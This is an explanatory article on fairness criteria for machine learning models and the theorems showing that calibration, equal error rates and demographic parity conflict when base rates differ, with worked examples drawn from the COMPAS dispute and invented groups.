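# Setting several trustworthiness targets at once, and the proofs that fairness and calibration criteria conflict

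## The criteria, the properties and what a joint target is

A trustworthiness target is a numerical limit on a machine learning model's behaviour, such as an accuracy of at least 90%, or a gap of at most five percentage points between the error rates of two groups of people. Builders and regulators set these targets because a model can be accurate on average and still treat one group worse than another, leak personal records from its training data, or fail when someone tampers with its input. They usually want a single model to meet several targets at once, but no model can meet some combinations. The best-known cases concern fairness. In 2016 a dispute broke out over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, and researchers soon proved that the two sides' fairness criteria conflict whenever the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, except in a few special cases.

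Lists of trustworthiness properties vary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists transparency, explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy. A list from IBM Research (2022) also includes uncertainty communication and value alignment. Fairness has the most competing definitions, and they conflict with each other and with the other properties.

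### Scores, decisions and the four cells

Suppose a model predicts whether a defendant will face a new arrest within two years. It takes in what the court knows about the defendant, such as age and prior convictions (the features), and returns a score S between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of a new arrest. A decision rule then turns the score into a yes or a no, usually by applying a threshold, such as flagging everyone whose score exceeds 0.5.

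D = 1 means that a person is flagged, and D = 0 that they are not. Y = 1 means that the outcome turns out to be true for that person, and Y = 0 that it does not. G is the person's group. The base rate of group A, P(Y = 1 | G = A), is the share of its members for whom the outcome is true. People with Y = 1 are called the positive class, even when the outcome is a bad one.

The confusion matrix has four cells, one for each combination of decision and outcome. True positives are flagged people who have the outcome, and false positives are flagged people who do not. False negatives are unflagged people who have the outcome, and true negatives are unflagged people who do not.

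Most fairness criteria for decisions compare some ratio of these cells between groups, and much of the difficulty comes from the choice of denominator. The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the number of false positives divided by the number of people without the outcome. The false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1), is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people with the outcome. Precision, which many papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, P(Y = 1 | D = 1). The false omission rate is the share of unflagged people who have the outcome, P(Y = 1 | D = 0).

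The arithmetic below uses two invented groups of 1,000 people. The score takes only the values 0.8 and 0.2, and the decision rule flags everyone who scores 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with score 0.8 | 500 (400 have the outcome) | 200 (160 have the outcome) |
| People with score 0.2 | 500 (100 have the outcome) | 800 (160 have the outcome) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
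| True positives / false positives | 400 / 100 | 160 / 40 |
| False negatives / true negatives | 100 / 400 | 160 / 640 |
| Flagging rate | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False omission rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average score, people with the outcome | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score, people without it | 0.32 | 0.24 |

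A flag is equally reliable in both groups, since four out of five flagged people in each group are arrested again. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Half of the people in group B who are arrested again are not flagged. The threshold is the same for both groups. The error rates differ because group A has more people with a score of 0.8, and one in five of those people is not arrested again.

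The University of Toronto's *Fairness in Machine Learning* lecture notes contain a similar calculation with closer base rates, 52% and 45%. Precision is again 80% in both groups, and the false positive rates are 25% and 18%.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most criteria that compare groups fall into three families, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes: independence, separation and sufficiency.

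Independence means that the score has the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions this is demographic parity, which requires the decision rule to flag every group at the same rate, so P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). In the example the rates are 50% and 20%. The formula doesn't include the outcome Y, so even a flawless predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ, as Hardt, Price and Srebro pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to motivate for predicting reoffending.

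Separation applies the same comparison among people who share an outcome. It requires P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 0 and y = 1, which means the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Hardt and colleagues named this equalized odds. They also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the advantaged outcome, such as borrowers who will repay. The name "equal opportunity" causes confusion because the advantaged outcome can be either the positive or the negative class. For a loan model it is the positive class, so the term means equal true positive rates. When the model predicts something bad, it is the negative class, so the University of Toronto notes use the term for equal false positive rates.

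Some criteria in this family apply to the score itself. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines balance for the positive class, which means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, or E[S | Y = 1, G = A] = E[S | Y = 1, G = B], where E stands for the average. Balance for the negative class is the same condition with Y = 0. The example fails both, with averages of 0.68 and 0.50 for the positive class and 0.32 and 0.24 for the negative class. Software such as *Fairmetrics* (2025), a package for the statistics language R, lists the two balance conditions under separation, though they are weaker than full separation because two groups can have equal averages but different distributions. If the whole distribution of scores given the outcome is the same in both groups, every threshold produces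 equal error rates, which equal averages alone don't guarantee.

Sufficiency conditions on the score. Among people with the same score, the outcome must be equally common in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s. Calibration within groups is slightly stricter because it also requires that rate to equal the score: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s in every group g. If 60% of the people with score 0.8 had the outcome in both groups, sufficiency would hold but calibration would fail, and changing their score to 0.6 would fix it. Chouldechova calls the looser condition calibration. Ordinary training often produces approximate calibration within groups without explicitly requiring it, provided the features reveal group membership, because a score that matches the true chances also minimises prediction error.

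The counterpart for decisions is equal precision, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B). Chouldechova and many others call this predictive parity. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) uses that name only when precision and false omission rates are both equal across groups.

A calibrated score does not always give groups equal precision. It does in the running example only because the score there has two values. Suppose a score that is calibrated in both groups has two values above the threshold, 0.9 and 0.6. Group A has 300 people at 0.9 and 100 at 0.6, so 330 of its 400 flagged people have the outcome, a precision of 82.5%. Group B has 100 people at 0.9 and 300 at 0.6, so its precision is 67.5%. Benger and Ligett stress that even the true probabilities can give unequal precision, whereas if a score satisfies independence or separation, any decision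 made by applying a single threshold to it does too.

The denominators also reflect the concerns of different people. A defendant who will stay out of trouble cares how often such defendants are flagged, which is an error rate. A judge sees only the score and doesn't know who will stay out of trouble, so the judge cares how often flagged defendants do get into trouble. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) makes roughly this division, associating independence and separation with the person being evaluated and sufficiency with the decision maker. Smola and Smola restate in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) that any two of these families conflict when base rates differ, except in degenerate cases.

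An auditor can check all of these criteria using only each person's group, outcome, and score or decision. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. This is convenient when the model is a trade secret, but the criteria don't account for which features the model used or why. Individual fairness, under which similar people should receive similar predictions, lies outside the three families and also requires a measure of who counts as similar.

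### The other properties that get targets

Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right. It can make a useless model look better than it is. In the running example, a model that flags nobody is right for 59% of people.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence the trained model, and a number, epsilon (ε), sets that limit. If two training sets differ in only one person's record, the probability that training produces a model in any given set of possible models can differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns very little from the model about whether a given record was in the data. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. Builders usually reach a small ε by adding random noise during training.

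Vidal and Ferry's survey defines robustness as acceptable behaviour under perturbations, whether from noise, a shift in the population or an attack. Adversarial robustness is robustness to attacks. To measure it, the builder first specifies how an attacker may change an input, for example by altering each pixel of an image by a small amount. A common metric is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted change.

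Vidal and Ferry distinguish transparent models, such as short decision trees, which a person can read directly, from explainability methods, which generate an explanation after a prediction is made. That explanation can mislead. Explainability has no agreed unit of measurement, so in practice a target has to be a proxy, such as a cap on the number of features or the share of cases in which a simple stand-in model agrees with the complicated one.

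### Ranges, specifications and the frontier

A metric range is the interval in which a metric must lie. Exact equality between groups almost never occurs in real data, so Smola and Smola treat practical criteria as holding only up to a tolerance, and NIST, the US standards institute, advises organisations to define acceptable limits for a system's performance. A range can be too narrow to verify. Group B has only 200 flagged people, so its measured precision has a standard error of nearly three points, and nobody could verify a limit of one point.

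A specification is a list of metric ranges that one system must meet at the same time. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) describes a framework that translates stakeholders' wishes into such lists, which it calls policy tuples.

One possible specification for the running example has three ranges: accuracy of at least 70%, a precision gap of at most 5 points, and a false positive rate gap of at most 5 points. Four decision rules based on the same score give these results on average. Three of the rules choose some of the people to flag by lottery.

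| Decision rule | Accuracy | Precision gap (points) | False positive rate gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag everyone at 0.8 | 80% | 0 | 14.1 |
| Flag everyone at 0.8 in B, but only 270 of the 500 in A | 73.1% | 0 | 4.9 |
| Flag everyone at 0.8, plus 80 people at 0.2 in B | 77.6% | 17.1 | 4.7 |
| Flag everyone at 0.8, plus 100 people at 0.2 in A | 77% | 10 | 30.1 |

The rule that spares 230 people in group A meets all three ranges, so the specification is feasible, meaning that at least one model can meet it on the given task and data. But the rule also fails to flag another 184 people in group A who have the outcome, which raises the false omission rate there to 39%, compared with 20% in group B. It no longer satisfies predictive parity in Benger and Ligett's stricter sense.

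If the accuracy floor rises to 80%, the specification becomes infeasible for this score, since only the plain threshold reaches that accuracy. Feasibility always depends on what the builder may change. Benger and Ligett, for example, hold the score fixed and call a pair of values for precision and false omission rate feasible if some decision rule based on that score, randomized or not, attains it. The feasible region is the set of all such pairs. A builder who can collect new features and train a new score has more options.

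The Pareto frontier is the set of models for which no metric can improve without another getting worse. Flagging 100 extra people in group A is off the frontier, because the plain threshold does better in every column. None of the other three rules beats another in every column, so choosing among them means deciding how many points of unfairness a point of accuracy is worth. Papers often draw the frontier for just two quantities, as *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) does for separation and the usefulness of the predictions. A plot of accuracy against the false positive gap would make the rule with 80 extra flags in group B look better than the lottery in group A, and would not show the 17-point difference in precision.

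### Three reasons a specification can fail

When a builder cannot meet a specification, the cause may be logic, the data or the method, and each cause needs a different remedy.

A failure of logic means that the ranges contradict each other, so no model could meet them all. Suppose the specification for groups A and B requires 95% accuracy and flagging rates within five points of each other. A perfect predictor flags 50% of A and 32% of B, a gap of 18 points. Narrowing the gap to five points requires wrong decisions about at least 130 of the 2,000 people, so accuracy cannot exceed 93.5%. Better features and longer training will not help, so the specification has to change.

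The theorems about calibration and equal error rates are close to this kind, but they also assume something about the data. They make an exception for perfect prediction, so they apply only when the features leave some uncertainty about the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the limit then holds for any method of scoring, whether an algorithm or human judgment.

In a failure of data, the ranges are consistent, but the features carry too little information to meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by grouping people whose recorded features are identical. No procedure can distinguish between members of such a group, so if 80% of them have the outcome, any single decision about the whole group is wrong for at least 20% of them. In the running example, if the scores 0.8 and 0.2 already use all the information in the features, 90% accuracy is unachievable even though the target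 is consistent. The remedy is better features, which also help with some fairness criteria. Hardt and colleagues observe that equalized odds becomes easier to achieve as the predictor becomes more accurate, and they consider it an advantage of the criterion that it gives decision makers a reason to collect better data.

A failure of method means that a suitable model exists but training did not find it. Training is a search through possible models, and the standard search methods, including gradient-based training of neural networks, are heuristics with no general guarantee of finding the best one. Vidal and Ferry build on the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models can have nearly the same accuracy on a task. Some of these models may be fairer or simpler than the one that training found.

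A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a specification is infeasible. Exact optimisation, which Vidal and Ferry survey, gives stronger evidence because the solver either finds a model within the ranges or proves that the chosen class of models contains none. Solvers for one common type of problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware, and can now find some small decision trees and scoring systems that are provably optimal. Large neural networks are usually too big for such a proof, so a builder whose training runs keep missing the ranges may be unable to tell whether to search harder or collect better data.

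## Proofs that calibration and equal error rates conflict

A few lines of algebra rule out some specifications, so a builder can skip the search for a system that meets them. The oldest proofs of this kind come from psychologists who studied school and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. A college uses a test score much as a court uses a risk score. It predicts from the score how applicants will do and admits those above a cutoff.

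Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace that debate in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if predictions based on it were consistently too high or too low for members of one group. A test that is unbiased in this sense resembles a calibrated score, because the same result predicts the same performance in every group. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that Cleary's definition did not account for the unequal error rates that arise when base rates differ. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group, and wrote that the two kinds of definition "will always be in conflict". The running example meets Cleary's definition but not Thorndike's. The threshold flags 500 people in group A, where 500 have the outcome, but only 200 in group B, where 320 have it.

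Richard Darlington proved a version of this in the same year by rewriting the criteria as correlations. Suppose performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test score. Cleary's criterion then requires a correlation of 0.4 between group membership and test score (0.2 divided by 0.5), and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third criterion, that group membership makes no difference to the score once performance is known, requires 0.1 (0.2 times 0.5). The three values are equal only if the test predicts performance perfectly or group membership is uncorrelated with performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that parts of this translation also require the variables to follow a joint normal distribution, which Darlington didn't mention.

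*Bias in Selection*, by Cole, proposed equal opportunity for applicants who would succeed if selected, which means equal true positive rates. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues named equalized odds forty years later. Research on such definitions then largely stopped because nobody could establish which of the competing criteria a test should meet.

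### Calibration and balance

The best-known modern theorem, by Kleinberg and colleagues, concerns three conditions on a score: calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. A score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. The proof uses only weighted averages.

Start with one group, whose base rate is p. The 500 people in group A with a score of 0.8 have a total score of 400, and by calibration 400 of them have the outcome. The same match holds at every score value, so the total score of the group equals the number of its members who have the outcome. Dividing by the size of the group gives

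average score = p.

In group A the total is 500 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.2 = 500, an average of 0.5. In group B it is 200 × 0.8 + 800 × 0.2 = 320, an average of 0.32. Both averages match the base rates.

Now split the group by outcome. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not. A share p of the group has the outcome, so

p = px + (1 − p)y.

Moving px to the left and dividing by 1 − p gives

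y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Then y equals 1 − x multiplied by the odds, p/(1 − p). In group A, the odds are 1 and x is 0.68, so y must be 0.32. In group B, the odds are about 0.47 and x is 0.50, so y must be 0.235. These values match the averages in the table.

Finally, suppose that both balance conditions hold, so x and y are the same in the two groups. Then

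p_A/(1 − p_A) × (1 − x) = p_B/(1 − p_B) × (1 − x).

If x is less than 1, we can divide both sides by 1 − x, so the odds are equal and the base rates are too. If x equals 1, then y equals 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every person with the outcome must have a score of exactly 1 and every person without it a score of exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

In both exceptions, a score can meet all three conditions. A perfect score is calibrated and balanced. If the base rates are equal, so is a score that gives everyone the base rate, though it cannot tell people apart.

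The proof doesn't require full calibration, only that the average score in each group equals that group's base rate. It therefore also applies to scores whose errors cancel out within each group. Smola and Smola credit Stewart and colleagues (2024) with an even weaker assumption, under which the average score can differ from the base rate as long as the difference is the same in both groups. The yes-or-no outcome does matter, though, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cautions that the conflict need not carry over to predictions of a quantity.

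Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical test. Suppose more women than men carry a disease, and a test estimates each person's chance of being a carrier. Unless the test is perfect, at least one of three things must be true, whatever the biology of the disease: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, non-carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than non-carriers of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

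Exact equality is a lot to ask, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version with tolerances. Let all three conditions hold to within a relative error ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

At ε = 0.01, f is 0.105. The base rates in the running example differ by 0.18, which is more than f, so a score that met all three conditions to within 1% would have to average at least 0.895 among people with the outcome. The actual averages are 0.68 and 0.50. But f grows quickly, reaching about 0.32 at ε = 0.05. Once the tolerance exceeds about 2%, f is larger than the difference in base rates, and the theorem no longer restricts the scores for these groups.

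Smola and Smola give a bound that remains useful at looser tolerances. For a calibrated score, the sum (1 − x) + y in either group is at most the larger of the two balance gaps divided by the difference in base rates. If both balance gaps in the running example had to fall to 5 points, the sum could be at most 0.05/0.18, or about 0.28. The sum is now 0.64 in group A and 0.74 in group B, so the score would need to become far more accurate. The accounting paper turns this relation into an exact total, or unfairness budget, that a calibrated score must have.

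### Precision and error rates

A simpler argument applies to the decisions that courts and lenders act on. It uses Chouldechova's identity, which relates the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), precision (PPV) and the base rate.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of the pN people who have the outcome, the rule flags a share 1 − FNR, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. Precision fixes how many false positives come with them. At a precision of 80%, every four true positives bring one false positive, and in general every true positive brings (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

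FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. For group B it is 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9%.

If precision and the false negative rate are the same in two groups, only the odds p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side, so the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as the odds. Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, giving odds of 1.04 and 0.64. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants would have been 1.6 times as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did, which pushes the ratio up. The news organisation ProPublica found a ratio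 of nearly two.

ProPublica had measured error rates, and Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied with figures on precision. Both sets of figures could be right, but with these base rates COMPAS could not have met both sides' criteria, except in the cases described below. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates even at the higher cutoff they preferred.

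The gap in false positive rates matters if a flag brings a harsher penalty. Suppose every flagged defendant gets a sentence twelve months longer than an unflagged defendant. By Chouldechova's calculation, among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between the two groups' average sentences is twelve months times the gap. In the running example, those in group A get sentences 1.7 months longer on average.

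A builder can still equalise any two of the three rates if the third is allowed to differ between the groups. For example, to keep precision at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to group B's 5.9%, the rule could flag only 147 of the 500 people in group A with a score of 0.8, chosen at random. But it would miss 76% of the people in group A who have the outcome, compared with 50% in group B.

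Smola and Smola show that all three rates can be equal despite different base rates only when the rule has no true positives or no false positives. A rule with no false positives need not be perfect, because it can miss many people with the outcome as long as it misses the same share in each group. An auditor who flags only tax returns with documentary proof of fraud might come close to such a rule. The exception is therefore somewhat wider for decisions than for scores, although the features must still identify some people with certainty.

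### How rare the exceptions are

Neither exception is likely in practice. Smola and Smola use three standard datasets, and base rates differ between groups in all of them. In a US census dataset on income, the shares of men and women who earn more than $50,000 differ by 19.9 percentage points. Base rates differ by 8.6 points between white and non-white respondents in a newer California dataset, and by 13.2 points between black and white defendants in the COMPAS data after the usual filtering. Equal base rates are even less likely when a builder needs them across several groups.

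Perfect prediction would require everyone with the same recorded features to have the same outcome. That is hardly plausible for rearrest, which depends on what happens after the court makes its prediction, including where the police patrol. Better features bring a score closer to this exception but don't change the base rates, which depend on the population and on how the outcome is defined.

Calibrated scores can fail balance even when the groups have equal base rates. Suppose half of each group has the outcome. In one group the calibrated scores are 0.8 and 0.2, in equal numbers, and in the other they are 0.6 and 0.4. People with the outcome average 0.68 in the first group and 0.52 in the second, so balance fails. The builder can fix this by giving everyone 0.5, but then the scores don't distinguish between people at all. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a more informative solution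 exists only if one set of informative calibrated scores favours the first group and another favours the second, or if some set is already balanced. When people with identical features must all get the same score, deciding whether such a solution exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check.

### Conflicts between the three families

Calibration belongs to sufficiency, and equal error rates belong to separation. Adding independence produces two more conflicts, and Smola and Smola prove all three in a common framework. When base rates differ, the only scores that can satisfy a pair of families are these:

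| Families required together | Scores that satisfy both |
| --- | --- |
| Separation and sufficiency | A perfect score |
| Independence and separation | A score unrelated to the outcome |
| Independence and sufficiency | None |

The conflict between separation and sufficiency follows from the theorem above. If a score satisfies both, replacing each value with the actual rate of outcomes among people with that value makes the score calibrated. This also preserves separation, because the replacement is the same for everyone. The new score is calibrated and balanced, so by the theorem it must be perfect.

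For independence and separation, pick any threshold. Under separation both groups have the same true positive rate, TPR, and the same false positive rate. A group with base rate p then has a flagging rate of

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p(TPR − FPR).

With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, the rule flags 50% of group A and 39.2% of group B. Independence requires equal flagging rates, which are possible with different base rates only if TPR equals FPR. The rule then flags people who have the outcome as often as people who do not. Since this holds at every threshold, the score is no more informative about the outcome than a random number.

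Independence and sufficiency can never both hold when the groups' base rates differ. Independence means that both groups have the same distribution of scores, and sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same rate of outcomes in either group. Averaging those rates over the distribution gives each group's base rate, so the base rates would have to be equal. A perfect score fails independence, and a constant score fails sufficiency because it would correspond to a rate of 50% in group A and 32% in group B.

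The conflict between independence and separation also limits fair representation learning, a family of methods that transform the features so that any model later built on them will be fair. Smola and Smola show that transformed features satisfying both criteria carry no information about the outcome. These methods can therefore only approximate their goal.

Some metrics in different families can be satisfied together. Equal precision, for example, is weaker than sufficiency and is compatible with demographic parity. If the rule in the running example flags 200 of the 500 people in group A with a score of 0.8, it flags 20% of each group with a precision of 80% in both. The false omission rates still differ, at 42.5% and 20%, so the decisions violate sufficiency. Decisions based on a calibrated score can also have equal error rates, provided the decision rule may treat the same score differently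 in different groups.

### Keeping calibration and one constraint on errors

Calibration conflicts with the two balance conditions taken together, so a builder might keep calibration and give up one balance condition. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) worked out the consequences in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They define a score's false positive rate as y, the average score of people without the outcome, and its false negative rate as 1 − x, where x is the average score of people with the outcome.

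Plot y on the horizontal axis and 1 − x on the vertical axis. The equation from the proof becomes

1 − x = (1 − p)/p × y,

so all calibrated scores for a group lie on a straight line through the origin. The base rate fixes the slope, which is 1 for group A and about 2.1 for group B. The perfect score is at the origin. At the far end of the line is the score that gives everyone the base rate. Lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, which is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues in a picture.

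Calibration can be compatible with a single constraint on error rates. The constraint can be equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or an equal weighted sum of the two, which Pleiss and colleagues call a cost. They assume that neither group's score can be improved with the available data, so equalizing the cost requires raising it for the group where it is lower. Their method picks a random share α of that group and replaces each chosen person's score with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because a random sample of the group has the group's base rate.

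If the cost is the plain sum of the two rates, it is 0.64 in group A and 0.74 in group B. Giving everyone in A the base rate would raise A's cost to 1. The share needed is

α = (0.735 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.26.

So about 260 of the 1,000 people in group A would get a score of 0.5 instead of their own. The false positive and false negative rates would then add up to 0.74 in both groups, but the individual rates would still differ. Both would be 0.37 in group A, while group B would have a false positive rate of 0.24 and a false negative rate of 0.50.

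Equalizing false positive rates degrades the score more here. The rate is 0.32 in group A and 0.235 in group B, so group B's rate has to rise to 0.32. The highest rate a calibrated score can have in group B is the group's base rate, which is also 0.32, and the score reaches it only if everyone in the group gets the same score. If group A's rate were any higher, no calibrated solution would exist.

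Pleiss and colleagues reached this limit on the COMPAS data, where equalising the false positive rates would have required a score worse than a constant for white defendants. On income data they equalised the false negative rates of men and women, but the gap in false positive rates widened. The constraint did little harm only on a heart disease dataset, where the original scores already nearly met it.

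The obvious objection is that the method helps nobody. It makes the score worse for one group and selects at random who within that group bears the loss. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated score meeting the constraint can have lower error rates, though another method might spread the loss differently. They conclude that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to attempt a compromise.

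Adding a second, different cost constraint removes even this option. The four unknowns are the two error rates in each of the two groups. Calibration gives one linear equation per group, and each of the two cost constraints gives one more. Four independent linear equations in four unknowns have a single solution, and zero error satisfies all four, so only perfect scores meet all the constraints.

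This result also has an approximate version, but it is very loose. If the constraints hold up to small tolerances, the error rates are at most a constant times those tolerances. In the running example, where the two constraints are equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, the constant is more than 1.3 million. Pleiss and colleagues did not intend the bound to be tight. It shows that the impossibility weakens gradually as the constraints loosen, but it is no use for setting a tolerance.

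### Why no finite checklist certifies fairness

The theorems so far concern criteria that cannot all be met at once. Smola and Smola also prove that passing every criterion on any finite list does not certify a model as fair while the groups' data differ. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

For example, suppose the data record only whether a defendant is young and whether the defendant has prior convictions. In each of two groups, half the people are young and half have priors. In the first group only the young people have priors, and in the second only the older people do. A rule that flags young people flags half of each group, and so does a rule that flags people with priors. But a rule that flags young people with priors flags half of the first group and nobody in the second.

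Each group can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the share who are young, the share with priors and the share who are both. The first group is at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the second is at (0.5, 0.5, 0), so an arrow between them runs entirely along the third axis. Each fairness criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, which is zero if the arrow is perpendicular to that direction. Checks along the first two axes therefore show no difference between the groups.

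If there were only four possible kinds of person, three well-chosen criteria would be enough to detect any difference between two groups, because three averages would fully describe each group's data. Real features such as age and income can take a practically unlimited number of values, so no finite list of averages fully describes a group, and any finite set of criteria leaves some possible differences unchecked. Suppose two groups differ but satisfy every criterion in the set. The vector representing their difference is then perpendicular to every direction the criteria measure, and a new criterion that measures along that vector is violated. This argument does not depend on base rates, so it holds even when they are equal.

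In practice, a few criteria can cover much of the difference between groups. Smola and Smola measured how much of the squared distance between the groups remained after applying their best-chosen criteria. Two criteria reduced it to 10% on the COMPAS data. Reaching the same level took 12 criteria on the older income dataset and 30 on the California dataset.

The theorem is easy to overstate, partly because almost any comparison of averages counts as a fairness criterion under it. A model could violate a criterion that has no bearing on how anyone is treated, and Smola and Smola accept that its importance depends on the application. They also write that unfairness originates in the data and not in the algorithm. That follows only if fairness means that no comparison can tell the groups apart, which is much more than most people would demand of a court or a bank. Someone who cares about a limited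 set of comparisons can check only those. The framework covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and leaves out individual fairness and causal definitions of fairness.

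## How much unfairness must remain when the criteria are only partly met

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an imperfect score must violate at least one of their three conditions when base rates differ, but their theorem doesn't show how large the violation must be. A builder who will accept some violation of each condition needs to know how much total violation is unavoidable.

Hadi Elzayn and Jacob Goldin give an exact formula for a weighted total in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (January 2026). The formula requires the score to be calibrated over the whole population, meaning that among all people with score s, in both groups combined, a share s has the outcome. A score can be calibrated in this way and still be too high for one group and too low for the other.

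### The formula and its terms

Let G = 1 for people in group A and G = 0 for people in group B. Miscalibration at a score s is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with that score:

C(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 0).

Imbalance at an outcome y is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with that outcome:

B(y) = E[S | Y = y, G = 1] − E[S | Y = y, G = 0].

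Each violation has a weight. If group A makes up a share q of the people with score s, the weight of C(s) is w(s) = q(1 − q) × P(S = s). The weight of B(y), v(y), is calculated the same way from the people with outcome y. The factor q(1 − q) is highest when the two groups are equally common and zero when only one is present, so a violation counts for more when it concerns many people from both groups.

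The identity is

sum of w(s)C(s) over all scores + v(1)B(1) + v(0)B(0) = MSE × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)].

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (S − Y)². The term in brackets is the prevalence difference, which measures how much more common group A is among people with the outcome than among people without it. It is zero exactly when the base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

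In the running example, four out of five people with a score of 0.8 have the outcome, and each has a squared error of 0.04. The fifth does not have the outcome and has a squared error of 0.64, so the average is 0.16. The average is also 0.16 for people with a score of 0.2, so the overall MSE is 0.16. Group A accounts for 500 of the 820 people with the outcome (61.0%) and 500 of the 1,180 people without it (42.4%), a prevalence difference of 0.186. The budget is 0.16 × 0.186 = 0.0298.

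The score is calibrated within both groups, so miscalibration contributes nothing and the whole budget goes to imbalance:

| | Gap in average scores | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with the outcome | 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 | 0.610 × 0.390 × 0.41 = 0.098 | 0.0176 |
| People without the outcome | 0.32 − 0.235 = 0.085 | 0.424 × 0.576 × 0.59 = 0.144 | 0.0122 |

Dividing the budget of 0.0298 by the sum of the two weights converts it into an average gap. As long as the score stays calibrated within groups and its MSE stays at 0.16, the weighted average of the two balance gaps must be 12.3 points. To bring both gaps down to 5 points, the builder would need a score with an MSE of at most 0.065.

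### Deriving the identity

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. The law of total covariance splits it in two by means of a third quantity W:

Cov(U, V) = E[Cov(U, V | W)] + Cov(E[U | W], E[V | W]).

The first term measures variation among people who share a value of W. The second measures how the averages of U and V move together as W changes.

Within any set of people, the covariance between a quantity and group membership equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the groups' averages. The weighted miscalibration is therefore C = E[Cov(Y, G | S)], and the weighted imbalance is B = E[Cov(S, G | Y)].

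First, split the covariance of outcome and group by the score. Calibration over the whole population means that E[Y | S] = S, so

Cov(Y, G) = C + Cov(S, E[G | S]) = C + Cov(S, G).

In the running example both covariances are 0.045, so C is zero.

Next, split Cov(S, G) by the outcome. The second term is then the covariance of two quantities that depend only on a yes-or-no outcome, which equals Var(Y) times the amount by which each quantity differs between yes and no. Write d for the prevalence difference and m for the average score of people with the outcome minus that of people without it, with both groups pooled. Then

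Cov(S, G) = B + Var(Y) × m × d.

Here Var(Y) is 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.242 and m is 0.339, so the last term is 0.0152. Subtracting it from 0.045 leaves B = 0.0298.

By the same rule Cov(Y, G) = Var(Y) × d. Combining the three equations gives

B + C = Var(Y) × (1 − m) × d.

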